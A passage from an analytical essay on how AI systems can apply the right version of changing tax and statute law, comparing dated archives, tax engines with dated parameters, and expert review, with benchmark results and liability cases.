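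Court rulings can change what a provision means without changing its text. Item LVII of article 5 of Brazil's constitution, on the presumption of innocence, has had the same text since 1988. Binding decisions allowed imprisonment after a conviction at second instance in 1991, ruled it out in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and ruled it out again in 2019. A date filter would return identical text for all four periods. De Martim proposes recording each ruling as an event that changes the state of the provision, as an amendment does. This works less well for tacit repeal, in which a later law displaces an earlier one without mentioning it, because there may be no official date to record. De Martim recommends that the system flag such cases for a person instead of guessing.

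Cymbler and colleagues have taken a step towards including case law by linking 32,034 tax decisions to versions of the articles they cite. Their audit found that 98–99% of the links were correct, but it checked only whether the program had identified the right article. The program chose the version in force on the date of the decision. As the researchers note, courts often apply an older version to older facts, so some of the links probably lead to a version that the court didn't use.

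An archive of statutes also lacks administrative guidance. It can't supply the French ceiling per square metre, for example, and the French researchers excluded four questions about that ceiling from their scores. Someone would have to archive the guidance with its dates too, or the system would have to search the web for it, as Fan and colleagues' system does for court interpretations.

An archive also has to be maintained, and how much work that takes depends heavily on the country. A team working on French tax law can download the whole history from an official source. Cymbler and colleagues list Germany among the countries with similar services, but Prior and colleagues found no authoritative, machine-readable archive of past German law and had to use buzer.de, a private website. Where nobody has consolidated the older versions, a language model could try to do so, but *What Do LLM Judges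 Actually Verify?* cites tests in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and only 21% of chains of amendments.

Computing costs are less of an obstacle. VersionRAG used between 5,200 and 5,700 language-model tokens (words or parts of words) to add a version of a software manual, while a general-purpose graph system used at least 135,000. Most of the expense is probably in obtaining the texts and checking their dates.

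An archive that kept only some versions of the law to save money would fail to show which rule applied on some dates. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept about a quarter of the versions in their software collection, VersionRAG could still usually find the two remaining versions between which a change had happened, but it identified the exact version for only a fifth of the questions. If an archive showed only that the auditor's limit had risen between 2019 and 2022, G-GmbH could not tell how much it could recover for an audit in March 2020.

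## The view that changing figures belong in tested code

A dated archive can give the model the right version of a tax provision, but the model still has to find the rate in it and do the arithmetic. Some people would rather have programmers write rates, thresholds and formulas as code, put a date on every figure, and test the code against tax returns that experts have worked out. The language model then only gathers the facts the code needs and explains the result.

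Tax software companies already calculate returns with this kind of code, which they call a tax engine. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TaxCalcBench* that only about a dozen have ever been built for US taxes. They work for Column Tax, which built one, and argue that AI systems still need such engines because the IRS expects every line of a return to be right.

*Cosilico*, a chapter of the book *Society in Silico* written in late 2024 by the founder of the start-up Cosilico, sums up the approach as "The AI explains; the infrastructure calculates." The start-up builds on PolicyEngine, a nonprofit project with open-source code for taxes and benefits in the US, the UK and Canada. This code can calculate, for example, that a Connecticut family of four with an income of $47,000 qualifies for $475 a year from WIC, a nutrition programme. A language model then explains the steps in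 ordinary language, as another chapter of the book describes.

In France, members of parliament use a simulator built on OpenFisca, another open-source project, to see how a new rate would affect households and the budget. Government replies to such questions can take weeks, according to modparl's *From Paris*. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) went further in *Catala* and designed a programming language for law. Statutes often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it, sometimes in a different legal code, and Catala programs can have the same structure. Programmers write the Catala code in the same file as the legal text (*CUTECat*, 2024), which makes it easier to find what an amendment affects.

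### A rate with dates attached

A dated parameter is a figure that the programmer stores outside the formula, with the date from which each value applies. The formula refers to "the standard rate", and the program looks up the value for the as-of date. The standard rate of French corporate tax would look like this:

| Financial years opening from | Standard rate | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 33⅓% | Article 219 of the tax code |
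| 1 January 2019 | 31% | Article 219, as amended by the finance act for 2018 |
| 1 January 2020 | 28% | Same |
| 1 January 2021 | 26.5% | Same |
| 1 January 2022 | 25% | Same |

Consider a company with a profit of €800,000 that falls outside the special rules for small and very large companies. For 2018 and 2019, the formula is:

tax = 28% × the first €500,000 + standard rate × the rest

If the financial year opens on 1 January 2018, the program looks up 33⅓% and calculates €140,000 + €100,000 = €240,000. If the year opens on 1 January 2019 instead, the program looks up 31% and applies the same formula to the same profit, which gives €140,000 + €93,000 = €233,000.

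Cosilico's design also records when each value became known, much as De Martim recommends for archives.

Code doesn't automatically have dated parameters. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs. One function, which calculates the 2025 limit on the state and local tax deduction, has the $40,000 cap, the $500,000 income threshold and the $10,000 floor written into its formula, so changing the date would not change them. The researchers produced separate programs for 2024 and 2025.

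Some changes also need a new formula. When France gave large companies a different rate schedule in July 2019, a program needed a company's turnover to choose the rate. In the US, the volunteers behind OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, added three form programs for 2025. One of them has 282 lines and covers Schedule 1-A, the form for new deductions such as the one for tips.

### How worked returns expose a missed update

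A worked return contains a taxpayer's facts and the correct amounts. Suppose the programmers forget to add the 31% rate for 2019. The program will keep using 33⅓% and give €240,000 for the company above, but the worked return for 2019 lists €233,000, so the test will fail. The 2018 return is still useful because if a programmer replaces 33⅓% with 31% instead of adding a new row, the 2019 test will pass but the 2018 test will fail.

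For every figure that changes, the test suite needs a return whose result depends on it. A company with a profit of €400,000, for example, owes €112,000 in both years because the standard rate applies only above €500,000, so a test with that company would miss the error.

A missed annual update is easier to catch in US income tax, since inflation adjustments affect almost everyone. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, took 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022 and calculated each one under the previous year's law. Only 8.2% came out within a dollar of the correct tax. The median error was $151, and about half the results were off by at least 1%. Checking almost any worked return would therefore reveal a missed update.

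The expected amounts must come from somewhere other than the code. If a programmer runs the outdated program and saves its output as the correct answer, the test will pass. One source is an official test suite, such as the private one that lawyers wrote for the French tax administration. According to Bae, Mlang, an open-source tool that runs the administration's own income tax code, passed all 476 of the suite's usable tests for 2018. Another source is a separate program. PolicyEngine checks its results against TAXSIM, a long-established US tax calculator, and against a model from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Bae also notes that when researchers wrote the French family benefits in Catala and compared the results with other programs, they found a rule that OpenFisca had left out.

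### Can models do the calculation themselves?

The extra work of writing code makes sense only if models can't calculate reliably without it. Bock and colleagues tested this in July 2025 with 51 invented federal returns for tax year 2024. Each model received all the facts it needed, such as wages, filing status and dependants, and had to fill in the main tax form, Form 1040. A return counted as correct only if every line the researchers checked was exactly right, though a more lenient score allowed an error of up to $5 per line. They ran each test four times at each of five settings for how long the model could think.

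| Model | Every line exact | Every line within $5 | Individual lines exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.35% | 51.96% | 81.22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.45% | 42.65% | 78.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.98% | 41.18% | 77.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.04% | 38.24% | 77.40% |

Bock and colleagues compare these scores with 100% for the company's own tax engine. The engine scores 100% by design, because it was used to verify the answer key.

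Many of the small errors arose because the models applied the tax brackets directly, whereas the IRS requires people with a taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 used the right rates for the year and calculated 10% of $16,550 plus 12% of $9,450, which is $2,789. The table gives $2,792 for all heads of household from $26,000 up to $26,050, because it is based on the middle of each band.

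Other errors were larger. Models misjudged who qualified for credits, and a mistake on one line often spread to later ones. When calculating a health insurance credit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a poverty line of $15,060 instead of $14,580. The higher figure was newer, but the 2024 credit uses the previous year's poverty line. A programmer can write that one-year delay into the formula once.

Newer models score higher, but still not high enough to file returns without an engine. In October 2026, Han and colleagues published results for tax year 2025:

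| Model | Alone | With web search | One-pass program | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 85–95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 72.5–92.5% |

In the last two columns, the model wrote a program from the forms and instructions, and the program calculated the returns. For the repairs, the researchers ran each program on worked returns from OpenTaxSolver and had the model correct the program's mistakes. The ranges cover two repair methods, one of which showed the model exactly which lines were wrong. The final scores come from TaxCalcBench returns that the models hadn't seen during the repairs.

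The comparison is imperfect because, judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have scored the models on 50 returns and the programs on 40. If those 40 were among the 50, GPT-6 with web search could have got at most 83% of them right, which is still below the 95% for its unrepaired program. So GPT-6 could apparently turn the instructions into nearly correct code, but it couldn't follow them reliably when it worked through each return itself.

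In *TaxReasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on tax calculations that require finding and applying frequently updated regulations as well as doing the arithmetic. They tried several ways of prompting the models and supplying extra knowledge, but even the best models did much worse than people, mainly because they lacked knowledge of the rules or retrieved the wrong material. An engine with current parameters would supply the missing figures, which a calculator alone would not.

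Some evidence weighs against this view. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, questions about numbers and calculations were the easiest category for nearly every model, and the best model scored 87.97%. These models could search for legal sources and use a calculator. Bae also found that the US tax functions Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from memory were exact on 97.0% of returns, compared with 97.3% when it had the relevant law. But the returns were for 2013 to 2022, and the model had evidently learned the amounts for those years. GPT-OSS-120B, which hadn't, got only 47% of returns within 1% without the law and 57% with it.

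An engine also gives the same answer every time. Rivet's *TaxBench*, from an accounting firm that develops its own AI products, reports that the best model answered 77.2% of calculation questions correctly on one attempt, and estimates that it would get only 27.5% right five times in a row. The second figure is the first raised to the fifth power, which assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on every question. If it always fails on the same hard questions, it is more consistent than the estimate suggests. But Bock and colleagues did run their tests repeatedly, and found that models were inconsistent.

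### Rules that need judgement or interpretation

Code can only apply rules that a programmer can turn into definite conditions. In the auditor's case, a program could store the liability limits of €1 million and €1.5 million with their dates and calculate what G-GmbH recovers, but it couldn't decide whether P had been negligent.

Bae gives an example from German hospitals, which are entitled to provide certain operations only if they expect to perform a minimum number of them. Health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Of the hospital sites that were below the minimum and had no formal exception, 34% were still entitled for 2021 and 64% for 2022. A program with the correct minimum for each year would have got most of the 2022 cases wrong. Supporters of code can reply that it should calculate the threshold and leave the doubts to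 a person, but then the code answers only part of the question.

Even a computable rule may have more than one reading. In 2015, South Korea changed the test for whether a firm counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and a transitional provision let firms that already had that status keep it until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as code and compared the results with what listed firms disclosed in their annual reports. Including the transitional provision raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. Applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to every year changed only 3.5% of the decisions on firm size, so a team that updated every figure but missed the transitional provision would have overlooked the more important change.

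It was also unclear whether firms could have another three years of grace after March 2018. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. Tests written by someone who shared the programmer's reading would never have revealed the disagreement. Writing code at least forces the programmer to choose a reading, which a lawyer can then review.

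### Mistakes in the code

Translation can also go wrong in simpler ways. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. Such code follows the programming language's grammar but can still contain the wrong rate. In experiments with US benefits rules, described in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, models could help write code but needed outside knowledge and human oversight when the logic was complex.

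Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen parts of a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and proved that 43 were equivalent. Of the other seven, six contained errors by the model, and one revealed an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions said $200,000.

One mistake in code can affect many people. When GPT-5.5 wrote a program for 2024 tax returns, it got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong. Only 35.3% of returns were correct, although 91.4% of the individual amounts were. But correcting that line fixes all the affected returns, whereas a model that calculates each return separately may make a different mistake every time.

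Tests can only find mistakes in the code they run. The 51 returns for 2024 used 98.6% of the form's computed and input fields but only 73.1% of the program's branches (the paths it takes in different circumstances), so a program can pass every test with more than a quarter of its branches untested. *CUTECat* describes a tool that analyses a Catala program and generates test cases to cover more branches, but someone still has to work out the correct answers.

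### Late updates and wrong facts

Code, like an archive, can go out of date. Bae had to leave out tax year 2023 because the version of TAXSIM in the study mixed parameters from 2022 and 2023. TAXSIM's maintainers had not verified that year, but the program still returned an amount. An engine that calculated only the years someone had checked would be safer. Updating code can also be expensive when the formulas change, although building it is probably the greater obstacle. Han and colleagues note that Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

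Finally, a correct engine gives a wrong answer if it receives wrong facts. Suppose the French company's financial year runs from July 2018 to June 2019. If the language model enters 1 January 2019 as the opening date, the engine will calculate €233,000 instead of €240,000, and every test of the code will still pass. Rivet argues that getting the facts right is the hard part of an accountant's work, because clients often provide incomplete or incorrect information.

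*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests whether AI agents notice that facts are missing. Its answer key comes from 3,142 executable rules, each linked to an official source and checked by an accountant. In 55 invented cases for tax year 2025, the agents had to fill in a return and question a simulated taxpayer, who answered only what they asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting every key field right in 64.0% of cases. The agents also did the calculations themselves, so the score doesn't show how many failures came from missing facts.

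An engine can make such errors easier to catch. It needs a definite list of inputs, so it can stop if the opening date is missing and otherwise show the user the date before calculating the tax. The user may still confirm the wrong date, but the mistake is visible.

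## The view that a qualified person must check and answer for the advice

A tax engine can show users the date it is about to apply, but users who don't know why the date matters may well confirm the wrong one. Some people conclude that no source is safe on its own, including the live web, a dated archive and tested code. They want a qualified person to check the advice before anyone acts on it, and to take responsibility if it is wrong.

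This view combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about responsibility. An expert is supposed to notice mistakes that the system and its user miss. An adviser who can lose money or a licence also has a reason to be careful, and the client has someone to claim against. Expert checking and responsibility can exist separately. A company that promised to compensate users for its chatbot's mistakes would take responsibility without any expert checking the answers. An accountant who looks over a friend's chatbot answer as a favour does check it, but probably wouldn't compensate the friend for a mistake.

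An expert also needs a reliable source to check the advice against. In the auditor's case, a lawyer who read only the current text of section 323 would be misled just as the finance director was. The lawyer would have to know or suspect that the limit had changed, and then find the version in force in March 2020. So people who hold this view still need a dated archive or something like it, and they disagree with the archive's defenders only about whether it is enough.

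Accountants and lawyers have a commercial interest in this view, because they charge for checking the advice. But AI companies also tell users to consult professionals, and Microsoft told the consumer group Which? that its AI services "aren't designed or intended to replace professional advice".

### Duties that already apply

In the US, tax professionals already have to check what AI gives them. On 24 June 2026 the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert about generative AI, which Bramwell (2026) reprints in full in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*. The office explained how Circular 230, the Treasury's regulations for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, applies when they use AI, but it made no new rules. The office can discipline people who break these regulations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's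 *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

| Section of Circular 230 | Duty | What the office expects when AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | Due diligence | Verify the facts, citations and calculations |
| 10.35 | Competence | Understand both the law and the tool, including how the tool can fail |
| 10.36 | Adequate procedures in the firm | Train staff, monitor accuracy, vet outside tools and document all this |
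| 10.37 | Reasonable written advice | Confirm the facts and the law independently, and treat the AI's text as a starting point |

The alert is mainly about fabricated output. The office also lists bias and lack of transparency as limitations of generative AI, but doesn't mention outdated law. The alert's examples are lawyers whom courts punished, mostly over fake citations, and a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. The report contained invented quotations from a judge, and Deloitte reportedly agreed to refund part of its fee.

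The office tells practitioners to check the citations in legal documents and read the cases. That would catch invented citations but could easily miss the wrong version of a real section. But the general duties are broad enough to cover outdated law. Circular 230 requires people who give written advice to "relate applicable law and authorities to facts", and a limit that was not in force on the relevant date isn't applicable law.

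The head of a firm is unlikely to be disciplined for a single outdated figure. Under section 10.36, the people in charge face discipline only if their failure was wilful, reckless or grossly incompetent and members of the firm have repeatedly broken the rules. The same outdated figure in a whole season's tax returns might meet that standard.

An expert's approval can also go out of date. If an accountant had approved the $15,000 standard deduction in March 2025 and the firm had stored that answer for its chatbot to reuse, clients would still have received it as accountant-approved advice after the July change. The alert doesn't discuss whether practitioners should revisit earlier advice when the law changes. A firm that reuses approved answers could at least record the date of each approval and the version of the law it was based on, so that an amendment would prompt another check.

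It is hard to predict how strictly the IRS will enforce these duties. The agency planned to merge the office that issued the alert with its Return Preparer Office on 28 June, four days after the alert. Former officials and tax preparers' groups objected that the merger would create a conflict of interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS to Create New Office for Tax Professionals Starting June 28* (2026).

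### Outdated answers that experts caught

The duties in Circular 230 don't help people who ask a chatbot directly. On 10 March 2026 Jenkin, who has written about savings for years, asked the free version of ChatGPT for savings advice. It recommended a cash ISA, a tax-free savings account, partly because the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) would protect up to £85,000 if the provider failed. The limit had been £120,000 since 1 December 2025. Jenkin then asked how much of his savings the scheme protected, and ChatGPT gave the old limit again. It gave the right figure, explained the change and linked to the FSCS's website only after he told it to reveal its source.

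Jenkin noticed the error because he knew about the change. The answer would have looked correct to most savers, since £85,000 had been the limit for years. But his follow-up question required no expertise, and anyone who routinely asked for sources might have got the same correction.

This mistake would probably have cost little. Someone with £100,000 at one bank might have moved £15,000 elsewhere for no reason. ChatGPT also assumed that every provider belongs to the scheme, which could be much more expensive for a saver who chose one that doesn't. A reviewer who checked only whether the figures were current would miss that second error.

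In a later test, Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common personal finance questions. Its experts scored each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy.

| Tool | Marks for accuracy | Overall score | Outdated information in the published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 68% | None |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% | Capital gains tax rates |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 63% | Capital gains tax rates |
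| ChatGPT | 58% | 60% | A pensions advice service that no longer exists |
| Perplexity | 58% | 60% | None |

The accuracy figures are shares of the available marks, so Gemini's 67% doesn't mean that two thirds of its answers were right. Copilot came second for accuracy but gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. It did better when Which? asked how many ISAs a person could invest in, because its answer mentioned a forthcoming cut to the ISA allowance.

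Google replied that it had not been able to see the searches and that 15 questions weren't a representative sample. The limited sample is a good reason not to treat the scores as error rates for everyday use, but two of the tools did give outdated rates. OpenAI replied that its own tests with search enabled had gone differently, but one of ChatGPT's answers to Which? linked to a Reddit discussion, so it was apparently searching the web for at least some of the questions.

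A well-known example from an earlier Which? test, described in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, involves a false premise rather than outdated law. In September 2025, researchers asked six tools 40 questions, including how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance had been £20,000 since 2017 and had never been £25,000. The researchers had included the mistake on purpose to see whether the tools would notice. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity did, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave investment advice without pointing it out. Someone who followed that advice could have paid in too much and broken the tax authority's rules.

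Perplexity got the highest overall score in that test, 71%, according to the Which? press release *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. In the later test it shared last place with ChatGPT. The two tests used different questions and marking criteria, so Perplexity hasn't necessarily become worse. Still, it would be unwise to use either ranking to decide which tool's answers need no checking.

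### What an old tax rate costs

In the capital gains example, the possible cost is easy to calculate. On 30 October 2024 the British government raised the main rates of capital gains tax from 20% to 24% for higher-rate taxpayers and from 10% to 18% for basic-rate taxpayers. The new rates applied to sales from that day, so the 2024–25 tax year had two sets of rates.

Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer sells shares in 2026 and has a taxable gain of £20,000 after the annual exemption:

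- At the old rate: 20% × £20,000 = £4,000
- At the current rate: 24% × £20,000 = £4,800

Someone who relied on the old rate would therefore underestimate their tax by £800. For a basic-rate taxpayer whose whole gain falls within the basic-rate band, the error would be £1,600, because that rate rose by eight percentage points. The rates for a second home did not change on 30 October, because residential property was already taxed at 18% and 24%.

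The taxpayer would have owed £4,800 anyway, so the £800 isn't a cost of the bad advice. The costs are any interest and penalties, plus any losses from decisions based on the lower figure, such as selling this year instead of spreading the sale over two tax years. HMRC, the British tax authority, can charge a penalty of up to 30% of the unpaid tax for a careless mistake, which here would be up to £240.

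Someone is also more likely to discover a mistake caused by the old tax rate than one caused by the old deposit limit. HMRC has a reason to look for an underpayment, but nobody has much reason to tell savers that they split their money between two banks unnecessarily.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

In the US, taxpayers are responsible for their own returns. If they pay too little because of negligence, the IRS can add a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The penalty doesn't apply if they had "reasonable cause" for the mistake and acted in good faith. That depends on all the circumstances, but the most important is usually how much effort they made to work out the correct tax.

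Relying on a professional can count as reasonable cause. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court set three conditions: the adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise, the taxpayer must have supplied necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must have relied on the advice in good faith. A client whose accountant uses an outdated limit could therefore avoid the penalty but would still owe the tax.

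Taxpayers have a harder time blaming a computer program. In *Bunney v. Commissioner*, also decided in 2000, a taxpayer argued that he should not have to pay a penalty because he had used tax preparation software. The Tax Court rejected this, saying that such software is only as good as the information its user enters. That reasoning fits a taxpayer who typed in the wrong amount better than one who entered everything correctly into a program with last year's rates, so the second taxpayer could try to distinguish the case.

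A chatbot user would have a further difficulty, because official bodies have warned people not to rely on chatbots alone. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent organisation within the IRS, told taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and that they are responsible for what they report. It cited an informal test in which the *Washington Post* asked two tax companies' chatbots 16 complex questions. Up to half of the initial answers were inaccurate or irrelevant. Those chatbots are more than two years old, so the test is a poor guide to current accuracy, but taxpayers are still responsible for their returns.

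Bad advice on social media has had similar consequences. According to CBS News, which cites the National Taxpayer Advocate's annual report, the IRS imposed more than $160 million in penalties in one season on taxpayers who made improper claims linked to such advice. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), an opinion article, accuses accounting software companies of promoting AI tools while passing liability for errors on to their clients.

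Companies can be held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, found the airline negligent, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

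The ruling helps customers when a bank or pension provider's chatbot misstates the provider's own terms. It helps less when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about tax, because Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Moffatt won because the chatbot contradicted the airline's policy, and no one had shown that it was repeating an old policy.

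Several tax cases involving AI concern authorities that were false or did not support the argument. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British taxpayer appealing against a penalty gave the tribunal nine decisions that an AI system had invented. *Gunnarsson*, also in Britain, and *Clinco*, in the US, are other examples. Neither these rulings nor Deloitte's refund was based on a figure that had once been correct, so they don't show how a court would treat an outdated figure, or whether it would be more lenient because the user could have found the same figure in an official document.

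Many losses of this kind may be too small to take to court. A single American in the 22% tax bracket who claims a standard deduction of $15,000 for 2025 instead of $15,750 overpays by $165. If they use the 2026 figure of $16,100, they underpay by $77, and a 20% penalty would add about $15. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over such amounts, so a lack of court rulings would be weak evidence that outdated answers are rare.

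Even when a qualified person is clearly responsible, the client may not recover its full loss. P, the auditor in the G-GmbH case, was the kind of accountable professional this view calls for, but the company still has to bear €200,000 of its loss.

### Advice from outside the regulated system

In British retail finance, a customer's protection depends heavily on who gave the advice. If a bank's chatbot gave the old £85,000 limit, the bank would have to answer for it. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty rules require firms to communicate in a way that lets customers make properly informed decisions. A customer could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. These protections don't normally cover the same answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

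About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to a survey reported in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which Mills wrote for the FCA while he was one of its executive directors. Only around two in five people could correctly identify the protection they had when using the tools this way. Some of the others weren't sure, and some believed in protections that don't exist.

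Which? says people who receive inaccurate advice from an AI company can't currently claim compensation from it, though the Mills Review discussed the possibility. Mills recommended that the FCA first examine how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debts, and what harm results. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to extend its powers or leave things as they are. He wanted this done within three to six months of the review's publication on 6 July 2026, so by early January 2027 at the latest. His recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider and don't bind it, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

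Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several companies are involved. Some financial firms have built their services into ChatGPT, and customers may not know whether the firm or the model's developer is responsible for a mistake. Mills sketches how liability might work in different arrangements:

| How the customer gets the service | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| A bank's own AI app | The bank |
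| A general AI app connected to financial firms | The financial firm, and the AI company for its part as intermediary |
| An AI agent that the customer chose | The customer for the choice of provider, and the provider for carrying out the transaction |

Under the last arrangement, a customer whose agent picked an account because of an outdated tax allowance might have nobody to claim against, since the account provider could have done everything correctly.

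Mills also provides some evidence for checking advice before people see it. Debt advisers and consumer organisations told his team about clients who had received incorrect information from general-purpose AI. The advisers then had to guide them back to a safer course of action. Mills connects this with the "continued influence effect", in which misinformation still affects people's decisions even after someone corrects it. If the effect also applies to outdated rules, an expert who corrects a wrong answer later will be less useful than one who stops it from reaching the client.

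### Mistakes by officials

A human check improves accuracy only if the person doing it is accurate enough. Between February and May 2025, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tested IRS staff by posing as taxpayers at walk-in centres across the country. Each auditor asked one of three tax questions (TIGTA, *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance*, 2026).

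They made 91 visits to 82 centres and received full assistance on 61 of them. The answer was wrong on 28 of those 61 visits (46%). On nine of the other 30 visits, a security guard refused them entry, and on two the centre had closed unexpectedly. On the remaining 19, staff such as greeters gave incomplete or inaccurate answers in a brief conversation.

The error rate therefore depends on which visits count. It is 46% for the visits with full assistance. Adding the brief conversations to both the errors and the total gives 47 unsatisfactory answers in 80 visits, or 59%. The 59% figure is closer to what a walk-in visitor could expect, but it mixes wrong answers with incomplete ones. Neither figure can be projected to the whole country, because TIGTA chose centres near its own auditors.

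One question accounted for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. The auditor described a joint tax return whose refund had gone towards one spouse's old tax debt, and asked whether the other spouse could get their share. The questions about selling a home and about a tax credit for college costs produced four wrong answers each. TIGTA doesn't report how often its auditors asked each question, so the error rate for each can't be calculated.

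The staff had a good source in the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, a program that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then generates an answer. The IRS requires them to use it, and a January 2025 memorandum had warned that refusing or failing to do so could lead to disciplinary action. The auditors still saw that staff didn't always use it. Managers explained that some employees had trouble switching from account enquiries to tax law, while others tried to answer questions beyond their training.

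This is some evidence against the idea that accountability makes people careful, since these employees could face discipline for skipping the program and some skipped it anyway. It supports the case for good technical sources at least as much as the case for human checking. TIGTA used the program's answers as its answer key, so an employee who followed the program correctly would have passed. In December 2025 the IRS updated the centres' appointment system to include a reminder to use the program.

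The audit is limited evidence about expert reviewers. Staff at a walk-in centre aren't necessarily accountants or tax lawyers, and they were answering questions from scratch, whereas a reviewer has a draft to check. TIGTA also doesn't attribute any of the errors to an outdated rule. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that TIGTA found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable, so the audit's figures can't be compared with the chatbots' accuracy. The audit does show that knowing a person checked an answer isn't enough to judge its reliability. It also matters who the person was, what they checked it against and whether they actually did so.

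A better test would give qualified tax advisers a set of AI answers, some of which apply the wrong version of the law, and count how many of those they catch. Half the advisers could have a dated archive and half only their usual sources. If advisers without the archive caught most of the errors, that would strongly support relying on their expertise. If only those with the archive did, much of their success would be due to the dates.

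### Who can have an expert

Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills. About 16% of adults, or nine million people, already ask general-purpose AI apps financial questions. If a professional had to approve every answer, most of these people would probably get no answer or keep using a chatbot that nobody checks. Mills sees AI as a way to reach people who don't get advice now, but he also wants them to be better protected.

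Defenders of human checking can reply that it needn't cover every answer. An accountant's fee could exceed the $165 that someone loses by using the old standard deduction, but it would be small next to the €200,000 at stake for G-GmbH. A firm could send a question to an expert when the amount is large, the facts are old or the law has recently changed. To apply the last two criteria, though, the system has to identify the date the question concerns and have information about the amendment. If it wrongly treats a question as being about today's law, it may also fail to send it to an expert.

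The expert's role in each case matters too. Mills describes a spectrum of five roles for people who work with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant makes the decision after the AI compares options and recommends one. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, while an observer monitors the results and steps in only when something goes wrong. An observer would be unlikely to notice the wrong limit in the auditor's case, because the advice looks normal and the client probably wouldn't complain until a court rejected the claim for the last €200,000.

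An approver could catch this error, but only if the system displays the right information. If it displays the conclusion and a link to section 323, the approver may do no more than the finance director did. If it displays "audit opinion signed 10 March 2020" next to "text in force from 1 July 2021", even an approver who has never heard of the 2021 reform can see that the opinion was signed before that text took effect.

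## Does a model apply the version of the law that governs the case?

An approver who can see both dates may notice that a version took effect too late, but most people who ask a chatbot about the law see neither date and rely on the system to pick the right version. In tests in six countries, systems with a dated archive usually did this better, but their advantage ranged from very large to barely noticeable, depending on how the researchers chose their questions.

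### Changes after the model's training

The German study by Prior and colleagues compares web search with a dated archive most directly. A model drafted 697 questions from amendments to six federal statutes, and legal reviewers kept 312 of them. Of these, 115 depend on rules that changed after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of the two models in this part of the test had ended. The question about the tenant who objected to a notice by email is one example. Each model answered these questions without help, with its own web search tool, and with an archive limited to the statute versions in force on the date in the question. The table shows how often each model's answers earned full marks.

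| Model | Source | Outcome | Legal reasoning | Version applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | None | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated archive | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated archive | 87% | 51% | 70% |

The archive rows are for embedding search.

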